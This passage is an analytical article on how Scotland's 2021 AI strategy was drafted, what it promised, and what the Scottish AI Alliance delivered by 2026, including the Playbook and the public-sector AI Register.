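# Scotland's 2021 AI Strategy, "Trustworthy, Ethical and Inclusive"

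## How was Scotland's 2021 AI strategy made, and who shaped it?

Scotland's AI Strategy, "Trustworthy, Ethical and Inclusive", was a five-year national plan for artificial intelligence that the Scottish Government published on 22 March 2021. It aimed to make Scotland a leader in developing and using trustworthy, ethical and inclusive AI. It set out principles and a list of actions, and proposed a new body, the Scottish AI Alliance, to carry them out. A successor replaced it in March 2026.

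The Scottish Government holds only some of the powers that affect AI. The Scotland Act 1998 lists the matters reserved to the UK Parliament, and everything else is devolved to the Scottish Parliament and Government. Health, education, policing, economic development and most public services are devolved. Data protection, intellectual property and most equality law are reserved. AI is not listed as a separate subject, so who decides depends on how it is used and which law applies. For example, Scottish ministers can decide whether the NHS in Scotland adopts a system that reads breast scans, but they cannot change patients' data protection rights.

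The Scottish Government published *Scotland's Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021) before working out which regulatory and financial powers Scotland had and where it could only try to influence others. The strategy set that task for the first year after publication. According to *Programme 5*, the Scottish AI Alliance's progress note on the task, the detailed work began "later than initially hoped".

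The Data Lab, Scotland's innovation centre for data science and AI, ran the drafting process. It is part of the University of Edinburgh and supports companies and universities with funding, training and joint projects. On 23 October 2019 The Data Lab (2019) announced that the government had appointed it to coordinate the strategy as "an impartial convenor", and put the possible gain to the economy at £13 billion. "Impartial" was a generous description, because The Data Lab had an interest in the result. Two of its executives sat on the steering committee. Its chief executive, Gillian Docherty, joined a working group and became the first chair of the Alliance, and one of the published actions was to expand The Data Lab's services to business. None of this was secret, and a small country has few bodies able to do the job.

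### The steering committee and the scoping document

Before ministers promised an AI strategy, the technology trade body ScotlandIS, the telecoms company BT, the Scottish Council for Development and Industry and the Royal Society of Edinburgh had jointly proposed twenty actions for a national AI and data strategy, including an ethical approach to data. By mid-September 2019, an AI strategy was the Data Delivery Group's priority project for the year, according to Edinburgh Napier University's *Prof Emma Hart invited to join Scottish Government steering group* (2019). That same month, ministers committed to the strategy in the Programme for Government, their annual statement of plans.

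Kate Forbes chaired the steering committee, first as Minister for Public Finance and Digital Economy and later as Cabinet Secretary for Finance. According to the acknowledgements in the published strategy, sixteen bodies had seats besides the chair:

- companies and business organisations: Accenture, Dell Technologies, the analytics firm Merkle Aquila, the Federation of Small Businesses, ScotlandIS, and the Scottish Council for Development and Industry
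- research and innovation bodies: the Alan Turing Institute, the computer scientists' alliance SICSA, the medical AI centre iCAIRD, the innovation foundation Nesta, and The Data Lab
- public and civic bodies: the councils' association COSLA, Creative Scotland, the government's Enterprise and Skills Strategic Board, the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations, and the Scottish Trades Union Congress

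The strategy's leadership included representatives of unions and charities and an academic who works on AI ethics, but no one from an organisation devoted to human rights, privacy or children.

In January 2020 the committee published its first product, a scoping document titled "The AI of the Possible". It contained a proposed definition of AI, a draft vision with two strategic goals, a description of the Scottish AI sector and a set of themes for later work. The Scottish AI Alliance's announcement, *Scoping Document published!*, presented it as "a provocation" for people to react to. The public had the chance to comment on this document, but not on a draft of the strategy.

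### The consultation

In *The AI Of The Possible* (2020), the Scottish Government invited anyone to answer eight questions about the scoping document. The consultation opened on 17 February 2020 with a deadline of 27 March, but Covid-19 disrupted the timetable. FutureScot's *Developing Scotland’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2020) gave the closing date as 8 May, and the Scottish Government's consultation page lists the final closing date as 22 May.

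The government counted "over 80" responses. The Scottish AI Alliance's *Asking for Advice* gives the total as 83, with 29 from individuals and 52 from organisations, but does not explain why those add up to only 81. More than six in ten responses came from organisations. Most responses came from Scotland, with others from elsewhere in the UK, Europe and North America.

Respondents broadly supported the proposals. Five themes led the rest:

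- an ethical approach, perhaps in the form of a code, framework or set of principles
- a strategy centred on people and aligned with the National Performance Framework, the government's list of eleven outcomes for the country
- skills and training, so that everyone can understand and use AI as far as they need to
- case studies of responsible and beneficial AI that are easy to explain
- a continuing public dialogue

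The questions account for some of this. Question 2 asked whether the strategy should be people-centred and aligned with the National Performance Framework, and question 7 asked how to build confidence in AI as a "trusted, responsible and ethical tool". The call for case studies is stronger evidence of what respondents cared about than their agreement with those ideas, because none of the eight questions suggested case studies.

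That call had a visible effect on the published strategy, which contains eleven case studies, from breast screening in Aberdeen to video games. The government matched each one to a national outcome, with three under a competitive economy and none under human rights and freedom from discrimination.

### The public workshops

The Data Lab and the Scottish Government commissioned the Democratic Society, a non-profit that runs public participation projects, to hear from people who would not answer a government consultation. *The AI of The Possible* (Kambli, Cook and McBride, 2020) reports the results. The team had planned two weekend events, in Glasgow and Inverness, with 30 people at each. After the pandemic began, they moved the work online and ran 15 two-hour workshops between 10 June and 1 July 2020, with 49 participants in all.

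The team recruited participants with an open call, which it advertised through local groups, civil society networks and paid social media ads. It received 90 expressions of interest and chose people from a mix of backgrounds, giving priority to those who had applied for the cancelled events. Each family received £60, and each person who took part individually received £20. The team also offered technical help by phone and email.

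Each workshop had a facilitator, a note-taker and usually three to five participants. The participants began with two chatbots and short videos about AI, then worked through scenarios. In the workshop on the future of work, they chose the biggest challenge and opportunity that AI would bring to a warehouse worker, a bus driver and a teacher. In the workshop on ethics and bias, they discussed whether they were comfortable with police use of facial recognition and with AI in recruitment and healthcare. Both workshops ended with the participants' vision for Scotland, and the note-taker read back a summary for them to correct.

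Most participants were optimistic and hoped that AI would save time, detect cancer earlier, relieve teachers of marking and help disabled people to live independently. Their fears were more detailed. They worried about people who would lose their jobs and could not easily retrain, and about the loss of human contact. One participant proposed a protest in Glasgow's George Square to save bus drivers' jobs. They also raised bias against women and minorities, the power of large technology companies, consent forms that nobody reads, and the lack of anyone to hold responsible when a system makes a serious mistake. Rural participants pointed out that they still lacked decent broadband.

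Participants' suggestions included AI lessons in primary school, a code of ethics and a "badge of trust" for Scottish companies. Participants also thought Scotland could become a world leader in ethical AI, which is close to the vision the government published the following March. That vision may not have come from them, because the ethics workshops asked for a "vision for ethical AI in Scotland" and the project's video series included an interview about becoming a leader in the field.

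Kambli and colleagues acknowledged the limits of the exercise. They could not afford a random sample, and nobody over 65 took part, although they had invited people of that age. Participants needed a device and an internet connection. Men outnumbered women by 28 to 19. Fifteen participants came from Edinburgh and only four from Glasgow, a larger city. People from ethnic minorities made up 8 per cent of the group, compared with 4 per cent of the population, which the team thought reasonable given racial bias in AI. A few participants already dealt with AI in their jobs.

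The report says its participants represented a broad range of education levels. That claim deserves more doubt than the report expresses, because 30 of the 49 gave no information about their education, and 14 of the 19 who did had a degree.

A group like this can show which concerns people raise when they have two hours and some information, and how they reason about them. In the job scenarios, for instance, participants distinguished between driving a bus and looking after its passengers, which a survey would miss. But the results don't show how common any view is in Scotland. The report gives few counts and mostly uses words such as "several" and "the majority", and even exact counts from 49 volunteers would not represent a population of more than five million. The workshops also changed the opinions they were meant to collect. One participant told the group that fear of AI had given way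 to "positivity".

The original programme also included two separate workshops for children and young people, but these appear never to have taken place. All 15 workshops in the report were for families or individuals, and the only children recorded among the participants were four aged 12 to 17, though six people gave no age. The team also produced activity packs for young people to use at home, but these were more a way to inform children than to gather their views. The strategy therefore had very little input from children, even though it adopted UNICEF's guidance on AI for children. After the strategy was published, the Scottish AI Alliance worked with children and young people and held public panels on climate and on health and care, according to its *SAIA 5 Year Report* (2026).

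### Working groups, delay and drafting

The Data Lab had planned six working groups, with public services as one possible theme. Five met, and none was about public services. The Scottish AI Alliance's *An AI Strategy* (2020), a review of the year's progress, reports that each group held three workshops between July and early August 2020. The groups' themes were ethical and regulatory frameworks, skills and knowledge, data infrastructure, the development of AI products and services, and "joining the dots", which meant connecting the other four.

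Each group had about a dozen members, and ten people sat on both a group and the steering committee. Outside critics joined through the ethics group. Its members included the Scotland director of Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights; a policy officer from the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law across the UK; and the director of Close the Gap, which works on women's position in the labour market. The data infrastructure group included people from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Deloitte and the IT company CGI. The heads of the UK Government's Office for AI and of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and society, joined the group that connected the themes. Their membership linked the process to London, where the reserved powers are held.

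The consultation and the public workshops were originally meant to feed directly into these groups. But the reports on both came out in late September, after the groups had finished, so only unpublished results could have influenced the groups.

The strategy itself was also due in September 2020. When the two reports were published, the Scottish AI Alliance's *Ask, Listen, Reflect, Act* (2020) confirmed that Covid-19 had delayed it to spring 2021. The steering committee discussed the structure and content in November, when the working groups' report also came out. Drafting took place in January and February. The plan was to share the text with committee members and "other partners" for comment, and it did not include another public consultation.

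### What critics asked for and what the government published

The definition of AI drew objections from several sides. The government settled on "Technologies used to allow computers to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence", with visual perception, speech recognition and translation as examples. It adapted the wording from a 2018 House of Lords committee report.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, an international non-profit, thought the draft definition captured the essence of AI but would mislead people. Its *Response to Scotland's AI Strategy* (2020) argued that comparing AI with human intelligence leads the public to expect general ability from systems that are brittle and fail outside their narrow task. It also argued that exaggerated fears could then lead to excessive regulation and deter investors. It added that some AI, such as systems that shape behaviour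 on social media platforms, has no human parallel, and that the word "computers" suggests a desktop machine when the software may be running in any household device. The institute asked for an explanatory text beside the definition. UKCRC, a committee of UK computing researchers, also found the definition suitable on the whole but disliked the human comparison because machines can exceed people in scale and speed.

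The government kept both "human intelligence" and "computers" in the published version. A few sentences around the definition describe AI as a changing group of technologies, and a glossary at the back explains five technical terms. These provide part of what the institute wanted, but they don't warn readers about brittleness or about attributing human qualities to software.

Open Rights Group (2020) had a more basic complaint, which was that the definition had no clear purpose. It said people would want to know which forms of AI Scotland meant to adopt, in which sectors and with what effect, and that they could not learn this from a general definition. In *4 key recommendations for Scotland’s AI strategy*, the group warned that without those details the strategy could become a "high-level talking shop". The government still chose not to focus the strategy on particular trends or innovations,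 explaining that AI is broad and constantly evolving. This had some advantage in a five-year plan, since the chatbots that became popular in late 2022 fit the definition without any change. The drawback was that the strategy committed nobody to a position on any particular use, such as facial recognition in policing.

Open Rights Group also asked why robotics and automation were out of scope, given their likely importance to the economy. The published strategy still describes automation and "some aspects of robotics" as connected to AI but "not addressed directly", without giving a reason. This is at odds with the public workshops, where the scenarios about warehouse workers and bus drivers concerned automation and job losses were among the most frequent fears. The strategy does include an action to retrain displaced workers, so the government accepted that jobs would be displaced, but it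 left much of the cause outside its plan.

Open Rights Group wanted an assessment of the legal rules in each sector before anyone introduced AI there. Its model was a Scottish Parliament committee's inquiry into facial recognition. The inquiry concluded in February 2020, before Police Scotland had adopted the technology, that there was no justification for using it. The published strategy includes the general exercise on regulatory levers but no sector-by-sector assessment.

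Individual rights fared a little better. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people have the right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by machine, and to receive meaningful information about the logic behind them. Open Rights Group argued that these rights help little when the system is too complex to explain, when trade secrets protect it, or when the harm falls on a whole group. It suggested a "supercomplaint", which would let an organisation act on behalf of the people affected. The government promised to work out what steps would ensure that everyone "exercises their rights" and, from the second year, to set up an advocacy and recourse service "if appropriate". That qualification is harder to excuse because the government had the power to set up an advice service, even though it couldn't change the regulation.

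The campaigners' third request concerned the value of public data. They argued that a company that trains a system on NHS records keeps what the system has learned and can sell it elsewhere, even if the public service gained nothing. A workshop participant with experience of such projects had also complained that "the NHS gives away nearly everything and gets very little back". The strategy includes actions on "innovative procurement" and on unlocking the value of data for everyone's benefit, but none on who should own the resulting technology. Intellectual property law is reserved to the UK Parliament, but Scottish public bodies can negotiate ownership in their own contracts.

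Finally, Open Rights Group asked for an impact assessment before any AI project began and an evaluation afterwards, with the option of deciding against the technology. It cited a Dutch court's ruling earlier in 2020 against SyRI, a system the authorities had used, mainly in poor neighbourhoods, to calculate the risk of benefit fraud. The published strategy contains no such requirement. Its closest action, planned for the second year or later, is a register of "trusted algorithms" in the public sector, which would list systems that public bodies had already chosen.

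## What did the 2021 strategy promise?

The Scottish Government built the 2021 strategy around its vision of Scotland as a leader in trustworthy, ethical and inclusive AI, but did not define "leader" or explain how anyone would know when Scotland had become one. It did name four results that it hoped AI would help to bring about:

- a fairer country, whose values shape how it adopts AI
- a greener country, which makes better use of resources and develops low-carbon industries
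- a more prosperous country, where public trust supports innovation and AI creates high-value jobs
- an outward-looking country, which works on shared problems with partners abroad

Beneath the vision came two sets of principles, four working practices and three tracks of action.

The practices describe how the government meant to work. "Collective leadership" meant sharing the task through the Scottish AI Alliance. "Public sector leadership" meant that public bodies would lead by example and use AI responsibly. Being "open and engaging" meant advising developers and users of AI, drawing on good practice elsewhere, such as the ethics guidelines from the European Commission's expert group. "Adaptive learning" meant revising the Scottish AI Playbook, a practical guide to using AI, as the technology changed.

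The strategy did not make clear whether the Playbook already existed. The vision, principles and practices appear in a chapter called "The Scottish AI Playbook", but according to the list of actions, work on the Playbook would begin after publication. The law firm Pinsent Masons (2021) reported that Scotland had published both a strategy and a playbook.

### Principles for everyone and principles for children

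The general principles come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, which adopted them in 2019. In plain words, they are:

1. AI should benefit people and the planet.
2. Designers should respect the law, human rights, democratic values and diversity, and build in safeguards, such as a way for a person to step in.
3. People should be able to understand and challenge results that AI produces.
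4. AI systems should work safely and securely throughout their lives, and someone should keep checking them for risks.
5. Those who develop or run an AI system should answer for how it works.

The government chose principles of this kind for commercial as well as ethical reasons. It expected them to earn public trust and to improve Scotland's reputation as an ethical place to do business in a market where AI ethics was starting to matter.

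The principles for children are nine requirements from UNICEF's *Policy guidance on AI for children* (2020):

1. Use AI to support children's development and well-being.
2. Include children, both as users and in the design.
3. Treat all children fairly and without discrimination.
4. Protect their data and privacy.
5. Keep them safe.
6. Explain to children how AI affects them, and be accountable for it.
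7. Make sure that governments and businesses understand AI and children's rights.
8. Prepare children for AI as it is now and as it develops.
9. Create the conditions for everyone to contribute to child-centred AI.

Much of this overlaps with the OECD's list. The additions are easier to see in a real product, such as Alli-chat, an example from the strategy. Alli-chat was a chatbot app that helped young people manage their mental health. The company Voxsio developed it with young people, educational psychologists and the NHS. Users could talk about their feelings, and the app offered personalised conversations, information from trusted sources and activities for building resilience.

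The OECD principles would require such an app to be secure, reliable and open about how it works, with someone accountable for failures. All of that would apply equally to a chatbot for adults. UNICEF's guidance adds points that depend on the user's age:

- **Getting help from a person.** In 2018 the BBC tested two mental health chatbots that had passed as suitable for children, and neither responded properly to reports of sexual abuse. UNICEF says that AI should always direct children to human support on sensitive matters.
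- **Consent.** Parents need to consent to the use of younger children's data, and developers should ask again at key stages as the child grows up. In many countries children can consent for themselves from the age of 13, but UNICEF says that this does not make them adults.
- **Design and data.** Children should take part in the design, and the data behind the system should represent children of different ages and backgrounds.

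Voxsio involved young people in designing the app. In its case study, the government calls the app a "safe space" but does not explain what happened when a child disclosed abuse, whether a person could take over, or how long the company kept the conversations. Voxsio may have had good answers to these questions, but the government printed UNICEF's requirements nine pages later without applying them to its own example.

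The UNICEF guidance that the government adopted was a draft. UNICEF had issued version 1.0 in September 2020 for consultation and testing, and in *Growing up in an AI world* (2021) it announced that an updated version would follow at the end of November 2021. The guidance has since reached version 3.0 and has ten requirements, the first on regulation and oversight, according to *UNICEF: Guidance on AI and children*, a page from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC). The 2021 strategy promised regular reviews of its principles but did not commit the government to adopting later versions of the guidance.

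### Why UNICEF, and what happened to the children's rights law

The government linked its choice of UNICEF's guidance partly to its existing work in the Data for Children Collaborative, its partnership with UNICEF and the University of Edinburgh. In Mozambique, for example, the partnership was using machine learning to estimate population from satellite images, so that UNICEF could plan services such as vaccination where census figures were out of date.

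The other was a plan to put the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child (UNCRC) into Scots law. The UK had ratified the convention in 1991, which bound it internationally, but children could not directly enforce their rights under it in court. The Scottish Parliament passed a Bill to change this in March 2021, the month the strategy came out.

The UK Government's law officers then referred parts of the Bill to the UK Supreme Court. They accepted that the Scottish Parliament could incorporate the convention and objected only to how the Bill did so. In *Reference by the Attorney General and the Advocate General for Scotland* (2021), the court ruled unanimously on 6 October that four provisions went beyond the Scottish Parliament's powers. Three affected the UK Parliament's power to make laws for Scotland. They would have made courts read UK Acts in line with the convention where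 possible, strike down older UK Acts that conflicted with it, and declare newer ones incompatible. The fourth would have made it unlawful for any public authority to breach the convention in any of its functions, including those outside the Scottish Parliament's control. The Scottish Government's lawyers argued that courts could narrow this duty case by case, but the judges replied that the legislation itself had to be clear about its limits.

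The Scottish Parliament unanimously approved an amended Bill on 7 December 2023, and the duty took effect on 16 July 2024, according to the Scottish Government's *Taking a children's human rights approach*. By then the AI strategy had less than two years left.

The Scottish Parliament's *United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child (Incorporation) (Scotland) Act* (2024) makes it unlawful for public authorities to act incompatibly with the convention's requirements as the Act sets them out. The duty binds ministers, courts and public bodies, as well as private contractors when they carry out public functions. It covers only functions that come from Scottish legislation or the common law. It does not cover functions that come from UK Acts, even in devolved areas such as education, where a 1980 UK Act is still in force. Whether the duty applies to a public body's use of an AI system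 can therefore depend on which parliament created the power the body is using.

Children, their representatives, and the Children and Young People's Commissioner can take a public authority to court under the Act. Hall's *What's Next for UNCRC Litigation in Scotland?* (2026) reviews the first three cases and concludes that judges now expect public bodies to show that they actively considered children's rights. Ministers must also assess how new legislation and certain strategic decisions would affect children. The 5Rights Foundation's *Better EdTech Futures* reports that they have done this for their guidance on AI in schools.

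The Scottish Parliament's *Children (Withdrawal from Religious Education and Amendment of UNCRC Compatibility Duty) (Scotland) Act* (2026) will narrow the duty so that a public authority does not act unlawfully if an Act of the Scottish Parliament requires it to breach the convention. That part of the law was not yet in force in August 2026.

The 2024 Act incorporates the convention but does not give legal force to the AI guidance that UNICEF drew from it.

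### Three tracks and 38 actions

The first track, collective leadership, was to create the Alliance. The second, "foundations for success", covered skills, data, investment and public understanding. The third was to "build an AI powerhouse" by helping businesses and public services adopt AI and by earning Scotland a reputation for using it for social good.

The annex to the Scottish Government's *Artificial intelligence strategy* lists 38 numbered actions. Seven were for the first 100 days, which ended on 30 June 2021, and 18 were for the first year. The other 13 were for "Year 2 and beyond" and had no deadline.

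The actions also differ in how firm they are. Twelve are promises to produce something that people could later check for, such as a report, a programme or a new body. Ten are promises to make a plan, a decision or an agreement about what to do next. One is conditional, and fifteen describe continuing work, usually with a verb such as "support", "expand" or "improve" and no measure of how much.

| Action | When | Type |
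|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Set up the Scottish AI Alliance and start building a way for civil society to take part | First 100 days | Product |
| 1.2 Align the work with the Digital Strategy and a review of the technology sector | First 100 days | Continuing work |
| 1.3 Confirm priorities; set up task forces and communities of practice | Year 1 | Product |
| 1.4 Identify Scotland's regulatory and financial levers | Year 1 | Plan |
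| 1.5 Develop a way to spot high-growth companies, opportunities and benchmarks | Year 1 | Product |
| 1.6 Start a communications programme for the Alliance | Year 1 | Product |
| 1.7 Establish a strategy for engaging the public and non-tech businesses | Year 1 | Plan |
| 1.8 Publish a State of AI report, then repeat it every year | Year 1 | Product |
| 1.9 Review the Alliance's performance and adapt | Later | Continuing work |
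| 2.1 Begin work on the Playbook | First 100 days | Product |
| 2.2 Start a programme to unlock the value of data | First 100 days | Product |
| 2.3 Align the strategy with other national technology programmes | First 100 days | Continuing work |
| 2.4 Plan how to attract talent, businesses and investors | Year 1 | Plan |
| 2.5 Plan how to make better use of investment and research funding | Year 1 | Plan |
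| 2.6 Encourage the public to learn about AI online | Year 1 | Continuing work |
| 2.7 Determine how to make sure everyone benefits from AI and exercises their rights | Year 1 | Plan |
| 2.8 Propose a framework for unlocking the value of data | Year 1 | Plan |
| 2.9 Plan how to influence global standards and regulations | Year 1 | Plan |
| 2.10 Expand international collaboration on AI and children | Later | Continuing work |
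| 2.11 Lead a skills plan for education and business | Later | Plan |
| 2.12 Support retraining for displaced workers and people at risk of exclusion | Later | Continuing work |
| 2.13 Specify what data and digital infrastructure Scotland needs | Later | Plan |
| 2.14 Expand data platforms for analysts | Later | Continuing work |
| 2.15 Secure safe access to data for research in the public interest | Later | Continuing work |
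| 2.16 Speed up the use of common data standards in the public sector | Later | Continuing work |
| 2.17 Implement the data framework | Later | Continuing work |
| 3.1 Refresh a directory that connects users and makers of AI | First 100 days | Product |
| 3.2 Expand a challenge for companies on ethical, explainable AI in the public sector | First 100 days | Continuing work |
| 3.3 Establish an "AI for Good" programme | Year 1 | Product |
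| 3.4 Expand services from The Data Lab and others that help businesses adopt AI | Year 1 | Continuing work |
| 3.5 Develop the Playbook | Year 1 | Product |
| 3.6 Create opportunities for hands-on experience of AI | Year 1 | Continuing work |
| 3.7 Reach agreement on developing a public sector AI charter | Year 1 | Plan |
| 3.8 Audit AI activity in industry, universities and the public sector | Year 1 | Product |
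| 3.9 Create a register of trusted algorithms in the public sector | Later | Product |
| 3.10 Improve the public sector's capacity to adopt AI | Later | Continuing work |
| 3.11 Review and adapt the Playbook | Later | Continuing work |
| 3.12 Establish an advocacy and recourse service, "if appropriate" | Later | Conditional |

Eight of the 18 actions for the first year were plans, though some planning is reasonable at the start of a five-year programme. The actions most directly concerned with people's rights were among the weakest. The work on exercising rights (2.7) was only a plan. The government promised to reach agreement on developing a charter (3.7), but not to adopt one, and the advocacy and recourse service (3.12) was the only conditional action on the list.

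The strategy also gives inconsistent timings for its commitment to international collaboration on AI and children. The main text puts it in the first year, but the annex puts it in the second year or later.

### Money, targets and legal force

The strategy had no budget of its own. The £110 million it mentions was for data infrastructure and was part of the government's Infrastructure Investment Plan. Global Government Forum's *Scotland launches AI strategy with a focus on ethics and inclusion* (2021) reported that this plan would fund the strategy, but the government had said only that the money would help build the foundations for AI.

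*Scotland's AI Strategy Outlines Ambitious Plans to Become 'AI Powerhouse'* (Kelly) reported that Kate Forbes also announced a new funding programme for AI and data-driven innovation at the launch. Later that week the government put £7 million into the first year of a programme to make Scotland a technology hub. It is unclear whether these were the same programme. The £7 million was a response to a separate review of the technology sector, and the strategy lists no cost for any of its 38 actions.

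The strategy also set no numerical targets, although the government had figures it could have used as baselines. For instance, it knew that 960 students were taking AI degrees in Scotland in 2019–20, but it did not say how many there should be by 2026. Without targets, the annual State of AI report could describe activity but not show whether Scotland was making the progress it intended.

The strategy created no legal duties. The government would "be guided by" the OECD principles and would "adopt" UNICEF's guidance but only "consider" its nine requirements. Albert King, the government's chief data officer, went further at the launch and said the strategy would adhere to the OECD principles, according to Global Government Forum.

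Suppose a council used AI to decide which families a social worker should visit, and did not tell the families. A government promise to be guided by a principle of transparency would not specify what the council had to disclose or give the families or a regulator a way to enforce disclosure, as a binding rule would. The families would have to rely on other law, such as data protection, which applied before the strategy existed.

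The strategy made ministers accountable for its delivery through the annual report and their statements to the Scottish Parliament. This political accountability does not help a person harmed by a particular AI system.

The government argued for a voluntary approach on the grounds that AI policy needed the cooperation of people it did not control. FutureScot reported that Forbes described the strategy at its launch event as an "all of Scotland" approach, not just a government document. In the Scottish Government's launch statement, *Unlocking the potential of artificial intelligence*, Forbes called trust "the ultimate marker of success", and Gillian Docherty described a "Team Scotland" approach that would encourage collaboration across sectors. A guide is also easier to revise than a law when the technology is changing quickly.

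This is a reasonable argument for businesses and universities, especially because much of the relevant law is reserved to the UK Parliament. It is weaker for public bodies. The strategy named funding and procurement as possible levers, so ministers could have made the principles a condition of public money for AI from the start.

Voluntary guidance also has to be specific enough for people to use. In the summer of 2021, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute interviewed staff at public sector organisations across the UK for a trial of UNICEF's draft. Briggs, Aitken and Leslie report in *Is the public sector ready for child-centred AI?* that these organisations wanted more practical guidance, with recommendations for each sector, and were unsure which of the many documents on the subject to follow. The researchers held only 14 interviews, but these suggest that adopting the guidance was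 not enough for a school or hospital to know what to do. The Scottish strategy listed the nine requirements without adding instructions of its own.

### Reception in 2021

Law firms mostly treated the strategy as good news for business. Brodies called it a "significant commitment" and said that industry had broadly welcomed it. Matthew Godfrey-Faussett of Pinsent Masons thought it strengthened the opportunity for Scottish firms to lead in the field, but asked how much the European Union's planned AI rules would affect how Scotland carried out the strategy. Pinsent Masons also wrongly attributed the nine requirements to the UNCRC itself, which made them sound more binding than they were because Scotland was about to make the UNCRC law.

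Press coverage was mostly descriptive. *Trust and ethics placed at heart of Scotland's artificial intelligence strategy* (Davidson, 2021), published in the political magazine *Holyrood*, summarised the principles and actions and quoted Forbes and Docherty. FutureScot published praise from ScotlandIS, a member of the steering committee. It also reported on speakers from the breast screening programme and the satellite company Space Intelligence, both of which appear in the strategy's case studies. None of this coverage quoted a privacy or human rights campaigner, although Open Rights Group had published detailed objections the year before.

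At the launch, Stefaan Verhulst, a co-founder of the Governance Laboratory at New York University, praised the strategy for aiming to support humanity and not only industry. But he also told the government that it needed to start setting priorities, and suggested that it identify the 100 uses of AI that would matter most to Scotland. Forbes, too, said that the next task after the principles was to find "tangible, meaningful steps".

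## What was delivered between 2021 and 2026?

The Scottish AI Alliance, a partnership between The Data Lab and the Scottish Government, was responsible for turning the strategy's principles into practical steps. Many of the figures for its work come from its own five-year report, *Trustworthy, ethical and inclusive* (2026). The report has forewords from the minister, The Data Lab and the government's chief data officer, and is not an independent evaluation.

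### The Alliance and its costs

The government planned four "circles" for the Alliance: leadership, support, delivery and community. Two became working bodies, according to the Scottish AI Alliance's *Communications and Engagement*, part of its first yearly report. The Leadership Circle first met on 7 June 2021 and agreed to meet every quarter. The Support Circle, which did the daily work, consisted of the AI policy team in the government's Digital Directorate and a small team at The Data Lab, most of whom started in August 2021.

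The Delivery and Community Circles became an informal group of "critical friends". In November 2021 the Alliance moved them to The Data Lab's online forum, where it asked for their views on the Playbook. It decided to put larger pieces of work out to tender so that the people who did them would be paid.

A Leadership Group later replaced the Leadership Circle, and the Alliance added a Governance Group and a Community Advisory Group, the latter chaired by John Fitzgerald. Catriona Campbell succeeded Gillian Docherty as chair of the Alliance. Steph Wright of The Data Lab headed the Alliance's team, and Jeremy Darot was head of AI and data science at the Scottish Government.

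The Leadership Group led delivery and advised ministers. For example, it carried out the 2024 review at the request of Richard Lochhead, the innovation minister. But the Alliance was poorly placed to hold ministers to the strategy, because the government's policy team was half of the partnership.

The government does not appear to have published a budget for the Alliance. In November 2025 someone made a freedom of information request for total public spending on AI systems, services and strategies. The Scottish Government refused the request in *Data on Information pertaining to its Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2026), saying that finding the answer would cost more than £600, the legal limit for such requests.

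By 2024 the government had spent £236,989 on the competition to design the Scottish AI Register and £97,320 on the contract to run it, according to the Scottish Government's *Scottish Artificial Intelligence (AI) register, National Strategy for Economic Transformation*. The total was about £334,000.

### The Playbook

The government had promised to begin the Playbook within 100 days, and work started early. The Scottish AI Alliance's *Reports* page lists three pieces of research from 2021: feedback sessions at public events, workshops on who might use the Playbook, and a study of what six user groups needed.

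The Alliance launched the finished version in October 2024, with 17 months of the strategy left. Earlier versions existed, and the Scottish AI Alliance's *Impact Report* (2025) calls the October event a relaunch.

By then, the Alliance had talked to users and turned the Playbook, first intended as a starting point for anyone who wanted to explore AI, into a guide for businesses and other organisations that were beginning to adopt it. This was a sensible choice for a small team, but the general public had to find an introduction to AI elsewhere.

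The Playbook offers guidance on strategy, procurement and governance, a glossary, case studies, and a framework that divides AI adoption into six stages. It also links to 23 resources from 16 partners, including the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute. Although the programme was meant to encourage adoption, the Alliance told businesses that deciding against AI could be "a perfectly valid business decision".

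In the first months after the relaunch, the Scottish AI Alliance counted 642 downloads of the main guide, 228 of the glossary and 183 of an introductory guide. The website had received more than 15,000 visits by the end of the strategy. These figures show some interest, but not whether any organisation chose or used AI differently as a result. The best evidence of use is that the NHS Knowledge Network adopted the Playbook as guidance.

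The Alliance also learned that many small businesses could not find existing help, so it created a directory of organisations across Scotland that support AI adoption.

### The Scottish AI Register

The strategy promised a register of "trusted algorithms" in the public sector. In 2021 the government used CivTech, its programme for finding companies to solve public-sector problems, to hold a competition on how to give citizens "trust and agency" over the use of AI and algorithms. The Finnish company Saidot won, and the government launched the Scottish AI Register in March 2023, according to the Scottish AI Alliance's *Develop public sector capacity for AI adoption*.

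Dropping the word "trusted" made the Register's name more accurate. The Register includes systems that public bodies are still considering or testing, so listing a system discloses it without endorsing it.

An entry is meant to explain:

- what the system does and why the public body wants it
- which data it uses, including any personal data
- how it works and who is accountable for it
- its likely impact, risks and possible biases
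- where a person oversees it and how someone can challenge a decision

The public can also ask questions and give feedback through the website. Staff in public bodies can use a separate area with information about risks and policy.

The Register opened with two entries. One was from the Scottish Children's Reporter Administration, which was investigating whether AI could help protect children from harm. The other was a system developed with the health service NHS 24 to improve disabled people's access to public services.

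Neil Hunter, the head of the children's body, said in a government press release that registration had brought it advice on ethics, rights and privacy while its work was still at an early stage. Such advice is most useful before an organisation has bought or built anything.

#### Which bodies have to use it?

Official statements have given different answers:

- **March 2024:** The Scottish Government's *Increasing AI transparency* announced that registration would become mandatory for any use of AI in the public sector, starting with government departments.
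- **July 2025:** The Scottish Government's *Local Authority digital systems and use of artificial intelligence queries* (2025) described the Register as "currently voluntary", although the government expected public bodies to use it.
- **December 2025:** The Scottish Government replied to another request that ministers "have mandated" its use and that work to expand it was continuing.
- **March 2026:** In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Lochhead (2026) wrote that use of the Register "remains mandated for the public sector".

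The Alliance's five-year report gives a narrower version, in which the requirement applies to the Scottish Government and its core agencies. That version fits the evidence best. In its July 2025 reply, the Scottish Government said it had focused first on its own departments and agencies because resources were limited.

Councils are an exception. Under the Verity House Agreement between the Scottish Government and local authorities, councils decide how to run their own services. The government told the same enquirer that it did not expect councils to report their use of AI, and that no law required them to. Councils run schools and social work, so a system that chose which families a social worker visits could go unregistered.

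None of these statements mentions a penalty for failing to register. *Record your AI system*, the Scottish Government's current guidance for digital projects, says teams "must" record relevant systems, even those they are only considering, but does not explain what happens if they don't.

#### How complete is it?

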